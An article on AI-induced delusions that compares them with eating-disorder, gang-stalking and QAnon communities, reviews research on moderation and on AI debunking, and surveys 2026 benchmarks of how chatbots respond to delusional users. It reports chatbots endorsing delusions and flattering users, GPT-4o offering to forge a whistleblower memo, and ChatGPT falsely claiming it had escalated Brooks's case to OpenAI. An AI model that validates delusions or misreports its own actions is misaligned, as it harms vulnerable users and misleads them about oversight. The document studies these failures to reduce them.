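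Posts about recovery can still resemble pro-eating-disorder content. *Blurring the Boundaries*, a study of recovery content on TikTok, describes an earlier analysis of 150 posts tagged as being about recovery. Many "transformation" videos borrowed the look of weight-loss videos and resembled thinspiration until they turned to recovery, so a viewer who swiped away early would see only the first part. Recovery communities also have some of the problems of the groups they oppose. For *Users’ perceptions of how an unmoderated eating disorder community may benefit*, Jones, Blodgett Salafia and Leonard (2022) surveyed 29 people in an unmoderated recovery community on Tumblr. Respondents valued the encouragement and acceptance but also mentioned competition and comparison.

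Regulating specific details works better than judging whether a post promotes eating disorders. In *That You Just Know You're Not Alone*, people who run recovery accounts on Instagram said they never post weights or other numbers. A moderator can apply that rule without deciding how ill anyone is, and a person who breaks it can delete the number and keep the rest of the post. On Twitter, some people with eating disorders put a warning above posts about food or weight. One woman in recovery told Feuston and colleagues that this let her scroll past anything that might set her back.

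Some smaller forums go further and give recovery its own section, apart from those for people who don't want to recover yet. Participants said this could work with active moderators and members who cared about the rules. Other groups set up a separate forum for recovery. *How a moderated online discussion forum facilitates support for young people* describes one on a charity's website, where registered young people who are looking towards recovery can post at any hour. Its purpose is clear from the start, so its moderators don't have to work out what each newcomer wants.

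The case for these arrangements is reasonable, but it rests on what people say about them rather than on measured recovery. Demand for the supportive part is fairly clear. In *The Only Place I Feel Understood*, a survey of adolescents and their caregivers, 71% of the young people with an eating disorder said they had found helpful content about it on social media. However, someone who is ill may find a post helpful that a doctor would not.

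### Does the comparison hold for AI delusions?

An eating disorder or an AI delusion can become part of a person's identity, and a community of people who share it offers company but makes it harder to give up. People banned over an AI delusion would very likely react in some of the ways that people with eating disorders described, such as feeling punished, opening new accounts or wording their posts more carefully. The history of Instagram's tags also somewhat supports the forecast in *Persona Parasitology* that filters would lead people to disguise their posts.

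The comparison is weakest on the most important question, the source of the reinforcement. On a pro-eating-disorder forum, other members supply the praise and rivalry, so closing the forum stops both, at least until the members find each other again. Someone with an AI delusion gets most of their reinforcement from private conversations with a chatbot, which a forum ban doesn't stop. Even if Reddit's ban had cured every member of r/proED, it would be poor evidence that r/accelerate's bans helped the people it removed.

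AI-sentience communities resemble r/proED more closely, because their members affirm one another's beliefs and bring those affirmations back to their chatbots. Closing one of these communities might interrupt part of a delusional spiral, but its members would also lose friends, and they would still have their chatbots.

Bystanders face different risks too. A photograph can make someone feel worse about their body in a second, but a long manifesto about recursion is unlikely to give its readers a delusion. Protecting casual viewers is the best argument for removing pro-eating-disorder content, and it applies only weakly to most posts about AI delusions. It is much stronger for prompts that bring out an "awakened" persona, because readers can use them at once, as they can tips for losing weight.

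Many people with eating disorders try to hide the illness from those around them, so a locked forum suits them. A person who believes they have made a world-changing discovery wants an audience, so they may reappear in public sooner after a ban. This is tiresome for moderators but gives sceptics and relatives another chance to reach them. Eating disorders also tend to last longer than AI delusions. Some of the people Feuston and colleagues interviewed had been part of these communities for many years, while several of the best-known AI delusions lasted weeks or months. Someone banned during an AI delusion may therefore have fewer old friends to lose, though this would not apply to long-standing members of forums for people with AI companions.

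A forum could adopt a fairly direct equivalent of the rule against posting numbers by prohibiting persona prompts and pasted chatbot text while letting people describe what happened to them in their own words. People who have recovered could then tell their stories without passing on the material that drew them in, and people who still hold their beliefs could ask questions without renouncing them first. The rule would need exceptions, because a short excerpt can help readers recognise what their own chatbot is doing.

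Harm reduction may carry over as well. An AI-sentience community could advise its members to sleep, keep taking prescribed medicine, stay in touch with a friend who doesn't use the chatbot, and wait a week before spending a large sum on the chatbot's advice. The moderators wouldn't have to decide whether a chatbot is conscious, and believers may accept the advice more readily from one another than from an outsider. This approach is untested, and some members would follow the advice and remain deluded. But they would be better rested, and someone outside the chat could still notice if they got worse.

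## What did communities learn from conspiracy beliefs?

People with delusions were using the internet to find one another long before chatbots. In the early 2000s, some of them published accounts of "mind control" on their own websites, describing attacks by governments, police or neighbours with microwaves, satellites or brain implants. Delusions have involved the technology of their time since at least 1810, when John Haslam described a patient who believed that an "air loom" was controlling him, according to *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*. People who ran "mind control" websites could link to one another, which made it easier for them than for Haslam's patient to meet others who felt the same.

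*‘Mind Control’ Experiences on the Internet* (Bell, Maiden and colleagues, 2006) tested whether online accounts of mind control were delusional and whether their writers formed a community. The researchers gave three psychiatrists, who did not know the purpose of the study, printouts of ten accounts each of mind control, cancer, depression and being stalked. All three judged every mind-control account to be delusional. Seven of the ten people who wrote those accounts also mentioned contact with psychiatric services.

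The researchers then followed the links from the ten sites. Sites in the resulting network were on average 1.6 links apart, compared with 4.5 in a random network of the same size. Bell and colleagues concluded that the sites' writers belonged to a community built around their beliefs. Ten sites are a small sample, and because every link started from one of them, the sites may appear more closely connected than they were. But even a loose community complicates the definition of a delusion.

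### Can a belief be a delusion if a group shares it?

The edition of the DSM then in use did not count a belief as a delusion if it was "accepted by other members of the person's culture or subculture". Bell and colleagues pointed out that, taken literally, this would let people "cure" themselves of a delusion by finding others online who shared it. The ICD-11 still has a similar condition. If joining a subreddit were enough to meet it, no member of an AI-sentience community could be considered delusional for believing that a chatbot is conscious.

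The exemption makes more sense if it depends on how someone came to hold the belief. It stops doctors from diagnosing people for what they learned from their family or church. The people who wrote the mind-control sites had probably felt persecuted before they found each other. Neuroanthropology's *Demons on the Web* (2008) quotes a news report from the same year in which Derrick Robinson, who became president of an organisation for people with such experiences, said he had suspected there were others but "wasn't real sure" until he found the community.

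The people who wrote about being targets of mind control disagreed about who was responsible. One blamed the Dutch government, another the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and a third some ex-military neighbours. They could agree that mind-control technology existed, but the others couldn't confirm that the Dutch government was using it on one of them. Similarly, an AI-sentience community can make it normal to believe that chatbots are conscious, but not that a chatbot has chosen you to save the world. A clinician can ask whether the belief or the group came first, and how much of the belief is about the person who holds it.

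### What gang-stalking forums offer their members

Some people believe that a large, organised group is following and harassing them, often through small acts such as coughing or dirty looks in the street. They call this gang-stalking. Sheridan, James and Roth (2020), in *The Phenomenology of Group Stalking (‘Gang-Stalking’)*, cite survey data suggesting that up to 0.66% of women and 0.17% of men in Western countries have this experience at some point in their lives.

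*Linguistic Analysis of Online Communication About a Novel Persecutory Belief System (Gangstalking)* (Lustig, Brookes and Hunt, 2021) examined 2,749 posts from the largest gangstalking forum, which had about 14,000 members. Members often wrote about "the gangstalking", as if its existence were already settled. They used words like "seems" when unsure about a detail, such as whether a particular man had followed them, but not when discussing whether gangstalking was real. They also spent a lot of time discussing how to gather evidence to convince others.

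Many members believed that their persecutors were trying to make them look mentally ill so that nobody would listen to them. A stranger who tells them to see a psychiatrist is therefore doing what the theory predicts. This somewhat supports the worry that people with AI delusions could take a moderator's ban or diagnosis as proof of persecution, at least if they already feel persecuted. The support is weaker when the belief is a happy one, because someone who thinks they have discovered a law of physics may have no theory about why others disagree.

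The forum gave its members company and let them speak without being dismissed. But Lustig and colleagues warn that it may also have strengthened their beliefs and discouraged them from seeking treatment. A forensic psychiatrist quoted in Tulane University's *Internet diagnoses interfere with treatment, says forensic psychiatrist* similarly called such material "potentially destructive" for susceptible people. None of this shows what happened to members over time. The study covered less than seven weeks of posts and could not include 80 threads deleted by their posters, some of whom may have changed their minds.

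Members occasionally told one another that an account was too extreme and that its author needed help. Such a warning might be easier to accept from a fellow believer than from an outsider, but it also lets the person giving it feel sane by comparison.

### Where QAnon users went after a ban

QAnon is a conspiracy theory about a secret group of powerful child abusers who supposedly plotted against Donald Trump. Reddit banned r/GreatAwakening, its largest QAnon forum, on 18 September 2018 for repeated rule violations, after members harassed someone they mistook for a shooting suspect. Many members moved to Voat, an unmoderated imitation of Reddit that closed in December 2020.

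In *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023), Monti, Cinelli and colleagues compared these users with those of r/FatPeopleHate, a forum for mocking overweight people that Reddit banned in 2015. They counted how many active members kept posting anywhere on Reddit during the next six months. They assumed that the surge of new users in each forum's replacement on Voat came from Reddit, and they estimated how many people used both sites from accounts with the same username on each.

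Suppose V members joined Voat and a share ρ of the matched accounts also stayed on Reddit. Then ρV people used both sites, and (1 − ρ)V left Reddit for Voat. For r/GreatAwakening, V was 12,049 and ρ was 0.59, so about 4,900 of its 24,569 active members moved completely. The same arithmetic gives the other shares:

| After the ban | r/GreatAwakening | r/FatPeopleHate |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on Reddit, did not join Voat | 29% | 65% |
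| Stayed on Reddit and joined Voat | 29% | 15% |
| Left Reddit for Voat | 20% | 4% |
| Left Reddit, did not join Voat | 22% | 16% |

QAnon users were twice as likely as the others to leave Reddit and about five times as likely to move to Voat completely. Those who moved completely posted 11.3 messages a month on Voat, compared with 7.0 for those who used both sites. About 17% of the links between members who had commented on the same posts reappeared on Voat, more than chance would produce, whereas chance could explain the overlap for r/FatPeopleHate.

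The ban still had some of the effect that Reddit presumably wanted. Most users posted less on Voat than they had on Reddit, and more than a fifth of the QAnon forum's active members stopped posting on Reddit without joining Voat. Nobody knows whether they lost interest, went to a third site or kept reading without posting. That share is a rough estimate, because r/GreatAwakening had over 71,000 subscribers, most of whom had not posted in the previous six months. If some of them joined Voat after the ban, the researchers would have counted them as active members who migrated.

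After Reddit's ban, the share of toxic messages rose from 28% to 36% among QAnon users who moved to Voat. The increase was slightly larger for r/FatPeopleHate, so it may not mean that the ban radicalised QAnon users. On a site without moderators, people may simply write what Reddit's moderators would have removed.

If Reddit closed an AI-sentience community, its most committed members would probably regroup elsewhere, as many QAnon users did. But a person banned individually over an AI delusion usually has no fellow believers on the forum to leave with.

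### Warnings, bans and recovery forums

Reddit can also quarantine a subreddit, which puts it behind a warning and hides it from search without closing it. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examines how this affected r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum, and r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump supporters where users also spread conspiracy theories.

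The researchers projected each forum's earlier trend forward and compared it with what happened after the quarantine. New users fell by 79.5% on r/TheRedPill and 58% on r/The_Donald. Existing members used as much misogynistic or racist language as before. Activity halved on r/TheRedPill but hardly changed on r/The_Donald.

The quarantines may have reduced the number of newcomers by less than these figures. Chandrasekharan and colleagues ran the same analysis on two sets of 100 similar subreddits that Reddit had not quarantined, and new users fell there too, by 32% and 41% on average. They suggest that the quarantines also depressed activity in those subreddits, but something else may have been reducing new users across Reddit. The declines in the quarantined forums were still larger than in nearly all the others, so the quarantines very likely deterred people. This fits what happened in the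 quarantined eating-disorder subreddit in Feuston's study.

A quarantine therefore seems to protect people who are only curious more than it changes committed members, and Instagram's blocked tags probably had the same effect. Quarantining an AI-sentience community would do little for someone who is already convinced and knows where to find it.

Bans may also help by leading people to forums that support them in leaving a movement. In *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?*, Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025) used activity on 48 comparable subreddits to predict activity on r/exredpill, a support forum for people leaving anti-feminist movements. After Reddit banned r/Braincels in 2019, activity on r/exredpill was 88% higher than predicted, and the number of newcomers was 174% higher. After Reddit banned r/MGTOW in 2021, they were 65% and 32% higher. Quarantines had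 no clear effect of this kind.

The researchers did not track anyone's beliefs, so the newcomers' posts in a recovery forum are not evidence that they recovered. But the researchers found no surge of hostile comments, which suggests the newcomers did not come mainly to cause trouble. A ban may push the most committed members towards a place like Voat while giving members who already had doubts a reason to look for help. Members with doubts need somewhere to go, which strengthens the case for moderators to name a support group when they remove someone over an AI delusion.

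### The people around a believer

Relatives of QAnon believers share their stories on the subreddit r/QAnonCasualties. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (Doan, Russo and De Francisci Morales, 2026) used language models and statistical clustering to analyse 12,747 of these stories and sort the believers into six overlapping types. These included people who had followed YouTube's recommendations to increasingly extreme videos and people who saw the theory as biblical prophecy.

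The emotions in a post depended partly on the type of believer it described. Relatives were more likely to express anger and disgust when they thought the person had deliberately chosen an ideology, and fear and sadness when the person seemed to be deteriorating. For one type, the process began with a health crisis or drug use and sometimes included psychotic episodes. This type most closely resembles the severe AI delusions that relatives have described to the Human Line Project.

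This suggests that moderators of a forum for relatives should expect members to have quite different needs. Someone furious with their brother may mostly want to be heard, while someone frightened for him may need a crisis number. The stories don't show how often each situation occurs, because people whose relationships survived had less reason to post. They also give only one side, so a father who appears in a post as an extremist might describe himself as lonely.

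Doan and colleagues cite earlier research that linked having a loved one who believes in a conspiracy theory to anxiety and post-traumatic stress, and other research that found relatives need specialised support. These findings, though not about AI, support the decision by Human Line's moderators to give relatives their own channel. r/QAnonCasualties goes further and exists mainly for relatives and friends, which gives its members less chance to hear from former believers.

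### How people stop believing

Former believers have told researchers how they came to stop believing in conspiracy theories. Russo and colleagues summarise interviews with people who had believed that aircraft trails contain secret chemicals, as well as work by Engel, Phadke and Mitra (2023). Some came across a contrary account by accident. Others listened to a friend they trusted, or wanted to be accepted again by people who didn't share the belief. QAnon followers became disillusioned when predictions failed.

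The recoveries of Brooks, Nicholls and James fit this pattern. Nobody answered Brooks's warnings, and Nicholls and James came across Brooks's story by chance. None of the three credits a stranger who argued with them on a forum. However, few people tell these stories, and those who leave a belief gradually may not remember a turning point.

*The Cognitive Science of Extremist Ideologies Online* (2021) suggests that some people leave extremist groups because the group's explanations no longer satisfy them, perhaps after talking to critics. If so, an argument that seems to fail may still help months later. This hypothesis would be hard to test, because researchers would need to know about conversations that happened long before anyone left.

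Adverts can also show people opposing material they weren't looking for. The Redirect Method, which Google's Jigsaw unit developed with partners, used adverts to reach people searching for Islamic State propaganda and offered them videos that contradicted it. Clicks and viewing time show whether people saw the videos but not whether they changed their minds. Similar adverts could show Brooks's story to people who search for signs that a chatbot is conscious. But many people with an AI delusion would ask the chatbot instead and never see the advert.

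### Can a conversation with an AI weaken a false belief?

The strongest evidence that facts can change a believer's mind comes from experiments in which a chatbot did the persuading. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo then answered those reasons over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. Among those who discussed their theory, confidence in it fell by about 20%, so someone who had been 80% sure would typically be about 64% sure afterwards. Their confidence was still lower two months later.

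In 2026, the journal *Science* attached a warning to the study. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* says the researchers applied their inclusion rules inconsistently and a coding error added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers, and the reduction is still about 20%.

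Replications make the result more convincing than the correction alone would. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who was not involved in the original study, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). Most of the other replications share authors with the original. They include *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) and *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026), in which Republicans with the strongest belief in election fraud changed their minds the most.

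The most useful replication for anyone replying to a post is Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*. In two experiments with 2,193 American adults, they changed the conversation in one way at a time to see what made it work:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard, first experiment | 10.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
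| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI told to inform and not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Standard, second experiment | 14.6 |
| One tailored message and no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the AI used more stories and appeals to empathy, which did not work nearly as well. A single message with relevant evidence had most of the effect of a whole conversation. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so tone and length may matter somewhat, but the evidence clearly matters more.

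*Just the Facts* suggests that people might do equally well if they could supply comparable evidence. That is encouraging for someone answering a newcomer who has a mistaken theory but no delusion. It supports short replies that address the newcomer's reasons, for example by pointing out that an equation adds a mass to a frequency. The messages in the experiment were more like these replies than like general remarks about how language models work.

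Most participants still leaned towards their conspiracy theory afterwards. Among those who started above the midpoint of the scale, 17% in the first experiment and 23% in the second ended below it after the standard conversation. People whose friends and family largely agreed with them also became less sure, by about seven points more than the control group. The effect was not significantly smaller when friends and family agreed more. But the question was about friends and family, so the result provides little evidence about people who socialise mainly in a forum for believers.

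New beliefs are harder to counter because nobody has yet gathered the evidence against them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about each event by about seven points compared with an unrelated conversation, and were more effective than a fixed list of facts. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the AI relied more on asking questions and advising people to wait for evidence. A volunteer could use the same approach with someone who believes they have made a discovery that no expert has examined.

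AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told chatbots to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The chatbots could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the theory trusted AI more afterward. A later correction reversed the effect. Of these experiments, this one most resembles a delusional spiral, but participants had a single conversation with a chatbot that had been told which side to argue, while people with AI delusions often had hundreds with one that went along with what they said.

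### Why the trials may not apply to delusions

The participants in these trials were volunteers who completed online surveys, passed attention checks and wrote coherent answers, so they are unlikely to have included anyone who hadn't slept for four nights. The researchers selected people for believing a conspiracy theory, not for having a psychiatric disorder, so the trials may have included few or no people with delusions.

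A more basic difficulty is that delusions by definition resist contrary evidence, while the trials show that many conspiracy beliefs weaken in response to it. A person who becomes much less certain after reading one good message did not have a fixed belief. The results for very confident participants don't remove this difficulty, because people can be certain of something they have never seriously examined.

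The available evidence also differs. A chatbot discussing the assassination of President Kennedy can draw on decades of investigation, but there is no comparable body of evidence about whether one person's chatbot has become conscious. A volunteer can explain why chatbots claim to be conscious, but it is much harder to prove that this particular chatbot isn't an exception.

Evidence can still be useful in treating psychosis. Lustig and colleagues note that cognitive behavioural therapy for persecutory beliefs involves examining the evidence for and against them. But the therapist does this together with the patient, after building a relationship and learning in detail what the person believes. The trials show that ordinary conspiracy beliefs can be changed without a friendly relationship, but clinical practice suggests that changing delusions may require one.

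### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

QAnon gave its followers shared texts, an anonymous leader and public predictions. When a prediction failed, everyone could see it, and disappointed followers could find each other. In an AI delusion, the chatbot does much of what the leader and the other followers do for a QAnon believer. It can revise a failed prediction in private within seconds. Friends who want to point out the failure may not know about the prediction.

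The research on QAnon bans, like that on eating-disorder bans, therefore applies mainly to AI-sentience communities and much less to someone who talks mostly to a chatbot.

Gang-stalking is a better comparison for the belief itself, since each member of the forum believes that something extraordinary is happening to them personally. But thousands of people can believe that the same conspiracy is targeting them, and each new member seems to confirm it. Nicholls found that a belief in being the only chosen one can weaken when its holders meet. A belief that chatbots are conscious doesn't have this weakness, so it is probably the AI delusion most likely to turn into a lasting movement like the ones these studies describe.

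Most people with an AI delusion have not yet joined such a movement when they first post, so the people who reply can reach them before they do. Relatives of long-standing QAnon followers rarely had that chance, and it may last only until someone from an AI-sentience community also replies.

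## What can AI developers learn from these communities?

Developers can act sooner than any forum because AI delusions form during conversations with their products, often weeks before users post about them. But moderators and former believers have learned from experience what people in a delusion will listen to, and a chatbot could use many of the same approaches. How much that would help depends partly on how chatbots already behave, which three papers published in 2026 examine.

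### How do chatbots respond to delusions now?

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests models on real conversations, using excerpts of up to 20 messages from the transcripts of 18 people who had reported delusions or other psychological harm. Each model received the original conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. Every test started again from the original transcript, so the conversation never included the model's own earlier answers. GPT-5.1 rated the replies for 16 behaviours, and a model's score for a behaviour is the percentage of its replies that showed it. The "delusional" group below covers four of these behaviours, including endorsing a delusion.

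| Model that wrote the replies | Delusional behaviour | Facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots (mostly GPT-4o) | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% | 0.0% |

OpenAI's models have improved a great deal, but not steadily. GPT-4o did much worse on delusional behaviour than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 32.3%. Larger models aren't reliably safer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship behaviours, such as expressing romantic feelings for the user, in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A model can also do well on one measure and badly on another. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, seldom behaved delusionally (12.8%), but it discouraged users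 from harming themselves or others in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. The researchers advise against comparing companies because the models came out at different times. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since.

These scores exaggerate the everyday risk because the researchers chose excerpts in which a chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o did much better the second time, and some improvement was to be expected because the excerpts included some of its worst replies. But the test left out features of real apps, such as memory, that could make a chatbot behave worse.

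In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) instead created 30 fictional users based on 40 reported cases. A language model played each one in 16-turn conversations with six chatbots. Every character became more distressed as the conversation went on, in one version with a delusion and in a matching version without one. When there was a delusion, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed it to some degree in fewer than 5% of their replies, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller models.

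The weaker models recognised distress about equally often whether or not it was part of a delusion, but they did much less about it when it was. Chatbots directed users to help up to 4.5 times less often in those cases. The failures were associated with accepting more and more of the user's premises, not with acknowledging the user's feelings. This fits the advice to volunteers to show concern without endorsing the belief.

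GPT-5.5 seems to have done better in this test than GPT-5.4 did in DelusionEval. The models and scales differ, but the way the tests were set up may also explain the gap. Aquilina and colleagues let each chatbot write its own side of the conversation from the beginning, whereas Moore and colleagues had each chatbot take over after another had already agreed with the user many times. The best current models may be better at not starting a delusional spiral than at getting out of one. A user who pastes in old transcripts, or whose app remembers them, could put a new model in the middle of a spiral.

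Researchers usually test models through an API, a connection for software developers, rather than the app that most people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. A language model played the user, and research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand. Weighted by severity, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5 in the app, though GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic remark per turn. Through the API, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour as it did in the app, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less.

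The API results also changed quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, but by October it showed more helpful than harmful behaviour. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations for each version and agreement between the graders was moderate. Even so, developers can't assume that a test from two months ago describes what users are getting today.

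Companies publish some of their own test results in system cards, documents that accompany new models. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, argue in their lawsuit against OpenAI that the GPT-5 system card revealed badly inadequate testing. Raicu quotes Steven Adler, who used to lead safety research projects at OpenAI, as saying that companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them. Outside tests are therefore valuable, but none of these three covered a companion app such as Replika, the product in the Chail case.

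### Judging an idea without the conversation's history

In LessWrong's reality check, people take their idea to a model that has never seen it. Developers could build this check into a chatbot. Before telling a user that their idea overturns established physics, the chatbot could send the user's own description of it to a separate copy of the model, with no memory of the user, and show the user both answers.

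Moore and colleagues provide indirect support for this. When they added 350 earlier messages before an excerpt, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. They also found that each additional 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, even after controlling for how often earlier replies had shown it. Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's own earlier messages were the strongest influence on its later ones. A copy of the chatbot without those messages should be free of that influence, but neither group tested one.

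OpenAI has introduced a router that moves sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. This may not help much on its own. In DelusionEval, high reasoning effort reduced GPT-5.4's delusional behaviour by only 2.6 points, a difference that could be due to chance. In one case, a Qwen model reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story it was "alive" through the user's love. If the conversation history is the problem, a more careful model that reads the same history may still go along with it.

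ChatGPT also offers temporary chats, which Kirgis and colleagues used to stop one conversation from affecting the next. But users have to choose to start a temporary chat, and someone who is already certain of their beliefs has little reason to do so.

The wording of the fresh request also matters, because a request written by the original chatbot may carry over the flattery. Aquilina and colleagues tried having chatbots summarise the conversation before each reply, and separately tried having them assess the user's distress first, but neither significantly reduced how often the chatbots confirmed delusions. The only approach that worked was having the chatbot judge whether the user held a delusional belief and then write itself advice on how to respond. However, the models that most needed this step were unreliable at making the judgement.

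### Telling people early that others have heard the same thing

In OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026), Micky Small, now a Human Line moderator, recalls that she at first thought ChatGPT's claims were "absolutely insane." But the chatbot persisted, telling her she was 42,000 years old and describing her many lifetimes in detail, and "after a while it gets to feel real," she says.

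Small had doubts at the start, when being told the truth might have helped most. Chad Nicholls and James began to doubt only after months, when they came across Allan Brooks's story. A chatbot could tell users that story much sooner. When a user asks whether they have been chosen or whether their chatbot has woken up, the chatbot could answer that chatbots have told many people the same thing, that several later found it was false, and that one of them has described what happened.

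No developer seems to have announced such a feature, and nobody has tested one. New York and California have laws requiring something simpler, regular reminders to users that the chatbot is not human. *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, from the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, reports that researchers found the evidence does not support the assumption behind such laws, that reminders make people less attached. The reminders also don't address many AI delusions, because someone who believes a new kind of mind has contacted them already knows that it isn't human.

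A message about other people's experiences addresses the belief itself, but it could backfire. Users of AI-sentience communities already treat similar stories as evidence that chatbots are conscious, so the chatbot would have to include how the stories ended. A warning with too many details would also let some readers decide their case was different, as one reader of Mills's post did.

### Slowing down the urge to publish or raise the alarm

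Moderators see the results when a chatbot persuades someone to announce a discovery. LessWrong's reality check slows people down, whereas ChatGPT urged Brooks to contact the National Security Agency. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about vial tampering for a user who was suspicious of vaccines. It then said the memo looked like a real internal leak and offered to add a fake official denial.

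A developer could train a chatbot to hold back such offers until someone else has checked the claim, and to suggest a person who could check it. The chatbot should not refuse outright, because people find real security flaws and real whistleblowers need help with their letters. None of the three tests measured this behaviour separately, although the harmful-advice category in Kirgis and colleagues' audit would include some of it.

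Chatbots should also be accurate about whom they can contact. When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT said it was escalating the conversation, and hours later said that "multiple critical flags" had gone to OpenAI for human review, according to the transcripts described in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way of doing this. Another distressed user, who later died in an encounter with police, believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

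Adler told Fortune (2025) that he found the false reports "very disturbing and scary", even though he had worked at OpenAI for four years. He recommends giving a chatbot an up-to-date list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. Such testing is far easier than recognising a delusion, because the company knows which features its chatbot has.

### Directing people to other people as well as hotlines

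Human Line's members keep one another company, and clinicians advise relatives to stay in touch with the person affected. A crisis line doesn't provide long-term company or contact with family. An opinion article in Undark (2025) argued that platforms should include a way to move users from a chatbot to in-person help, and should stop mirroring delusions when signs of psychosis appear.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate a friend, relative or caregiver. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation first. Trained staff then review the case, which the company says it tries to do within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that asks them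 to check in and includes none of the chat. The announcement also mentions helplines, professionals and trusted people, but not peer support groups.

OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* gives suicide as the only subject that leads to a notification, so the feature does not cover delusions. A cheerful user who had quit their job because of a delusion that they must save the world would not trigger a notification, no matter how worried their family was.

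Many people also don't know it exists. A producer for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) set up a new account and heard nothing about the feature. When she asked, ChatGPT's voice mode suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature did not yet work by voice and that adoption had been good, but gave no numbers. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency. Another psychologist doubted that a chatbot could overcome a suicidal person's belief that they are a burden to others.

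Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, told NPR that people in her organisation's focus groups liked the idea of choosing a contact while they were thinking clearly. Choosing a contact in advance may also suit people who have had AI delusions, because some relapse. Someone who has recovered could ask ChatGPT to alert their sister if it starts calling them a prophet again. OpenAI could offer this first to people who have already had an episode, since they know what they are agreeing to. It would work less well for someone who comes to believe their sister is part of a plot, because users can remove their contact at any time.

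### Following up after a crisis

Human Line's moderators get in touch with members who disappear. After his delusion ended, Brooks contacted OpenAI's support team. According to Adler, he reported severe psychological harm and offered his full transcripts. OpenAI replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it had stored. When he asked for his report to go to the safety or legal team, he received a general message about chatbots making mistakes. He wrote a third time, with files attached, and again got no reply to the details.

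Adler acknowledges that OpenAI gets a huge number of questions and that many support staff have no training for users in crisis. A company could still send reports of psychological harm to a few trained staff, who could answer in their own words, mention a peer support group and write again after a week. Brooks had suicidal thoughts after learning that his discoveries were false, so a calm message complaining about ChatGPT can come from someone in danger.

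A chatbot could check in on the person, but that would draw them back to the product that had just misled them. An email from a staff member avoids this. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature leaves the check-in to a friend or relative, who may do it better than a company could, but it works only if the user has named one.

### Letting relatives and moderators report what they see

Relatives posted on Reddit in 2025 partly because they couldn't find anyone else to tell. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature only sends messages to the person the user chose, so relatives can't use it to reach the company. A developer could provide a form for anyone worried about a particular user. Staff could then review the user's stored conversations and change how the chatbot responds if the concern seems justified. They should not tell the person who submitted the form anything about the account, since an abusive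 former partner could submit one too.

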